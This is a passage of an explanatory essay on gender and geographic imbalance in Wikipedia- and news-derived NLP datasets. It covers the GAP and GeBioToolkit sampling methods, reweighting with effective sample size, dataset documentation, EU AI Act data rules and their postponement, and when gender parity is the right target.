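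Wikipedia's gaps affect systems whose users never visit the site, because knowledge bases copy facts from it and entity linkers use it to estimate who is prominent. This is a reason to improve it as a source of data, even though McRedmond (2026) may well be right, in *Wikipedia is a very odd target for the culture wars*, that there are better places to start tackling misogyny online.

### Drawing a balanced sample from Wikipedia

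Researchers can sample unevenly from a skewed source instead of waiting for it to change. Webster, Recasens and colleagues (2018) did this in *Mind the GAP* to test coreference resolution, the task of working out which person a word such as "she" refers to. Their software searched Wikipedia for passages with two names and a pronoun that could refer to either, and found nine with a masculine pronoun for every one with a feminine pronoun.

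To get equal numbers of feminine and masculine passages, the team picked feminine ones at nine times the rate of masculine ones and gave 8,604 passages to human annotators. The annotators found that in many of the feminine passages both names belonged to the same person, often because a woman had a stage name or a married name. The team dropped these passages, then discarded masculine ones until the numbers were equal again. After this and other filtering, 4,454 passages remained.

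The table shows the F1 scores of four existing systems on GAP's development set and on OntoNotes, an older collection on which all four had been trained or tuned:

| System | GAP, masculine | GAP, feminine | OntoNotes, masculine | OntoNotes, feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, 2013 | 55.4 | 45.5 | 47.7 | 53.2 |
| Neural, 2015 | 58.5 | 51.3 | 64.3 | 63.9 |
| Neural, 2016 | 68.4 | 59.9 | 61.9 | 58.0 |
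| Neural, 2017 | 67.2 | 62.2 | 68.9 | 51.9 |

On GAP, every system did worse on feminine pronouns, by 5 to 10 points. On OntoNotes, the differences ranged from 5.5 points in favour of feminine pronouns to 17 points against them. The OntoNotes results are probably less reliable, because the feminine examples came from only 104 groups of mentions, compared with 403 for the masculine examples, and each group was about one person or character. GAP spread its examples more widely, using each article at most once for each form of pronoun.

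The masculine and feminine examples in the balanced sample still involve different kinds of people. Webster and colleagues noticed that many of Wikipedia's feminine pronouns refer to film and television characters. Part of the difference in system performance between masculine and feminine pronouns on GAP could therefore come from plot summaries being harder or easier to follow than other text. GAP also doesn't measure a system's error rate on ordinary Wikipedia text, where masculine pronouns are far more common.

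#### GeBioToolkit

Costa-jussà, Li Lin and España-Bonet (2019), in *GeBioToolkit*, balanced a collection by discarding sentences about men. They wanted matching sentences in several languages to test machine translation, which often has to choose a gender that the original leaves open. Their software works in four steps:

1. List the living people with Wikipedia articles in every chosen language.
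2. Find sentences that have the same meaning in all those languages.
3. Infer each person's gender from whether "he" or "she" is more common in the article.
4. Remove sentences about the larger group until the two are equal.

For English, Spanish and Catalan, the software found 53,389 sentences about men and 28,016 about women, and it removed 47.5% of the men's to balance the two. Another step discarded sentences whose translations differed too much in length, which left 16,679 about men and 10,730 about women. If this step came after the balancing, it kept 60% of the men's sentences but only 38% of the women's, a difference the paper doesn't explain. The team restored the balance by taking 8,000 sentences about each gender for the main collection and 1,000 about each for a smaller one that people corrected by hand.

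Although the sentences were split equally between men and women, the main collection covers 2,741 men and 2,287 women (45.5% women). Occupations also remained unbalanced, most of all in sport, religion, and a category that combines law enforcement, social movements and the armed forces.

The language requirement was much more restrictive than the gender balancing. English Wikipedia had 922,120 articles about living people, but only 31,413 people had articles in all three languages. This requirement probably favours people known in Spain and international celebrities. Counting pronouns also leaves out anyone whose article has none and can't correctly classify a person who uses "they".

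### Reweighting

A researcher can instead keep every example and change how much each one counts:

weight = target share ÷ observed share

Women are 17.3% of the people in the *Times*–Freebase data that Stranisci and colleagues examined. Suppose a sample of 10,000 examples has the same proportion and the target is 50%. Each example about a woman gets a weight of 50 ÷ 17.3 = 2.89, and each example about a man gets 50 ÷ 82.7 = 0.60. The 1,730 examples about women then count as 5,000 in total, as do the 8,270 about men.

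This has a cost, because the result now depends heavily on a small number of examples. Statisticians estimate the cost with the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 10,000² ÷ 17,474, or about 5,700, so an average calculated from the weighted data is about as precise as one from 5,700 equally weighted examples. Weighting wastes less data than discarding men until 1,730 men and 1,730 women remained, which would leave only 3,460 examples. The formula is only a rough guide for training a model, which may memorise heavily weighted examples. It also assumes that the examples are independent, which isn't true of several sentences about the same person.

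Balancing a dataset by gender can change its geographic mix, as it did for Stranisci and colleagues. A researcher can avoid this by setting a weight for every combination of gender and origin, but the effort required rises quickly.

Suppose that 14% of the women and 20% of the men in the sample are from the Global South, and that the target is 50% women, with 85% of each gender from the South. Women from the South make up 2.4% of the examples but should make up 42.5%, so each example of them gets a weight of 17.5. Each example of a man from the North gets a weight of 0.11. The effective sample size falls to about 1,160, and one mislabelled sentence about a woman from the South counts as much as 155 correct ones about men from the North.

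If a group is absent, its observed share is zero and the formula yields no weight for it. Weighting also can't supply missing viewpoints. If a dataset's only Malian is the country's military ruler, a higher weight makes the ruler count for more but adds nothing from the opposition. Corrections to a trained model, such as removing gender information from embeddings, can't supply missing viewpoints either.

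Weighting by gender alone leaves skewed associations, such as the one between women and marriage, as strong as before. Correcting them requires separate weights for each combination of gender and relation.

### What a dataset statement should report

Users can choose a target or calculate weights only if they know who is in the data. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, surveyed over 200 datasets used in fairness research and found what they call a documentation debt, meaning that some datasets have too little documentation and others have information that doesn't reach the people who need it.

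Their example of the second problem is German Credit, a dataset of loan applicants. Many studies use it to test whether an algorithm treats women and men equally, although a 2019 report showed that the data do not reliably record the applicants' sex. Publishing that warning was evidently not enough to stop this use. A warning is more likely to work if it is distributed with the data, for instance in the file that people download.

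Several standard formats exist for documenting datasets. *Datasheets for Datasets* has over fifty questions about a dataset, from its purpose to its maintenance. *Data statements* cover the language of a text and the demographics of its speakers, and *Dataset Nutrition Labels* give numerical summaries. Fabris and colleagues added a shorter format, the data brief, because filling in the longer ones for hundreds of datasets was impractical.

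The most useful facts about a dataset mined from news fit in a short table. This one describes the *Times*–Freebase dataset, using figures from the studies discussed earlier. The dataset has several versions, so the group shares in the table may not match all of them.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source and country | One American newspaper, without its wire stories, matched to Freebase |
| Language | English |
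| Dates | Articles from 2005 and 2006 for training and 2007 for testing |
| Selection | Both names must share a sentence and have a relation in Freebase |
| Gender | 17.3% women |
| Origin | 12.2% born in the Global South, defined as former colonies with a Human Development Index below 0.8 |
| Missing attributes | No birthplace for 11% of people, so the Southern share could be from 11% to 22%; no gender or origin in the original files |
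| Reference populations | World: 49.7% women, 85% Global South. Wikidata: 24.1% and 17.2% |
| Representation ratios | Women: 0.35 against the world, 0.72 against Wikidata. Global South: 0.14 and 0.71 |
| Skewed associations | Women have 2.7 times as many relationship facts per person as men; men have seven times as many facts about positions held |
| Known errors | In a check of sentences pairing a person with their country, 38% did not state a nationality |
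| Poor uses | Estimating accuracy for small groups, such as African women |

A statement should give headcounts as well as percentages. CrossRE's 11.8% women, for example, seems to be only 55 people, which the percentage alone doesn't show. The statement should also include how the makers determined gender and origin, since looking people up in Wikidata leaves out those without entries. Publishing group totals avoids attaching a label such as ethnicity to each person, though people in very small groups can still be identifiable.

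### What EU law requires

The data rules in *Article 10* of the EU's AI Act apply only to high-risk systems. Training, validation and testing data for these systems must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must look for biases that could lead to discrimination, identify gaps in the data and work out how to address them. The data must also suit the place where the system will operate. The summary on the European Commission's page for the article, which is not legally binding, omits the qualifiers and states that data must be representative and free of errors.

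The Act's standard for data depends on a system's intended purpose and the people on whom it will be used. It does not require data to include equal numbers of women and men or to match the world's mix of nationalities. Data for a system used in Portugal could include too few Brazilians to reflect the people it will be used on there, even if Brazilians' share of the data is far larger than their share of the world's population.

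High-risk systems include remote biometric identification, which covers some uses of face recognition, and AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. A company that builds a relation extraction model or a research dataset into a high-risk system has to meet the requirements, even though the model or dataset is not high-risk in itself.

None of these data requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July 2026, postponed them:

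| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently representative". Technical standards could make the phrase more precise, but they are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one relevant standard, on quality management.

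The 2026 regulation also makes it easier to check for skew. Developers may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it afterwards. This permission now extends beyond high-risk systems, but developers of other systems don't have to check for bias.

#### Language models

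Companies that offer general-purpose models, including large language models, have a different duty to publish a summary of their training content. datos.gob.es (2025), the Spanish government's data portal, gives the dates as 2 August 2025 for new models and 2 August 2027 for those already on the market.

In its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), the European Commission hopes that these summaries will help other companies assess how diverse the data are, but they will help only a little. A large company must list the main datasets and the top 10% of the internet domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content, but it need not disclose the exact mix. A reader might learn that a model was trained on Wikipedia and an American newspaper, but not how much each contributed or how many women either covered. The mandatory parts also exclude material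 that a model looks up while answering, so they won't show which news outlets an AI search tool relies on.

### When parity is the right target

Including equal numbers of men and women would make some datasets false. Women could not sit in the British House of Commons before 1918, so a complete list of its members in 1900 is entirely male, and adding women to balance it would make it inaccurate. The list should match the actual membership, and omitting any member is an error, whatever their sex.

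A dataset of "notable people of 1900" is harder to judge because it should reflect that women had fewer routes to public office without repeating the choices of reference books that ignored women writers and organisers. The right target is everyone who would qualify if editors applied the same rule to women and men. Nobody can count that group exactly, so a compiler might compare several independent sources, including records of publishers, schools and unions, and report a range for its size.

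The target makeup of training data depends on where people will use the system. A face recognition system for the general public should work equally well for women and men, whatever their shares of Wikidata. Training on equal numbers of each may not achieve this, since balanced face datasets have had mixed results for identity matching, so developers need to test the finished system on each group.

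A test that compares a system's accuracy on questions about women and men usually works best with equal numbers of each. Suppose a system answers about 65% of questions correctly and the test has 4,000 independent questions. With 2,000 about women and 2,000 about men, the margin of error for the difference in accuracy is about three percentage points. With 400 about women and 3,600 about men, it is about five, so a real gap of four points could easily go unnoticed.

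Small groups need to be sampled above their share of the population. Malians are about 0.3% of the world's population, so a proportional test of 10,000 people would include about 30 of them. A tester could instead include 1,000 Malians and report their results separately, then weight each group's score by its share of the expected users to get an overall score.
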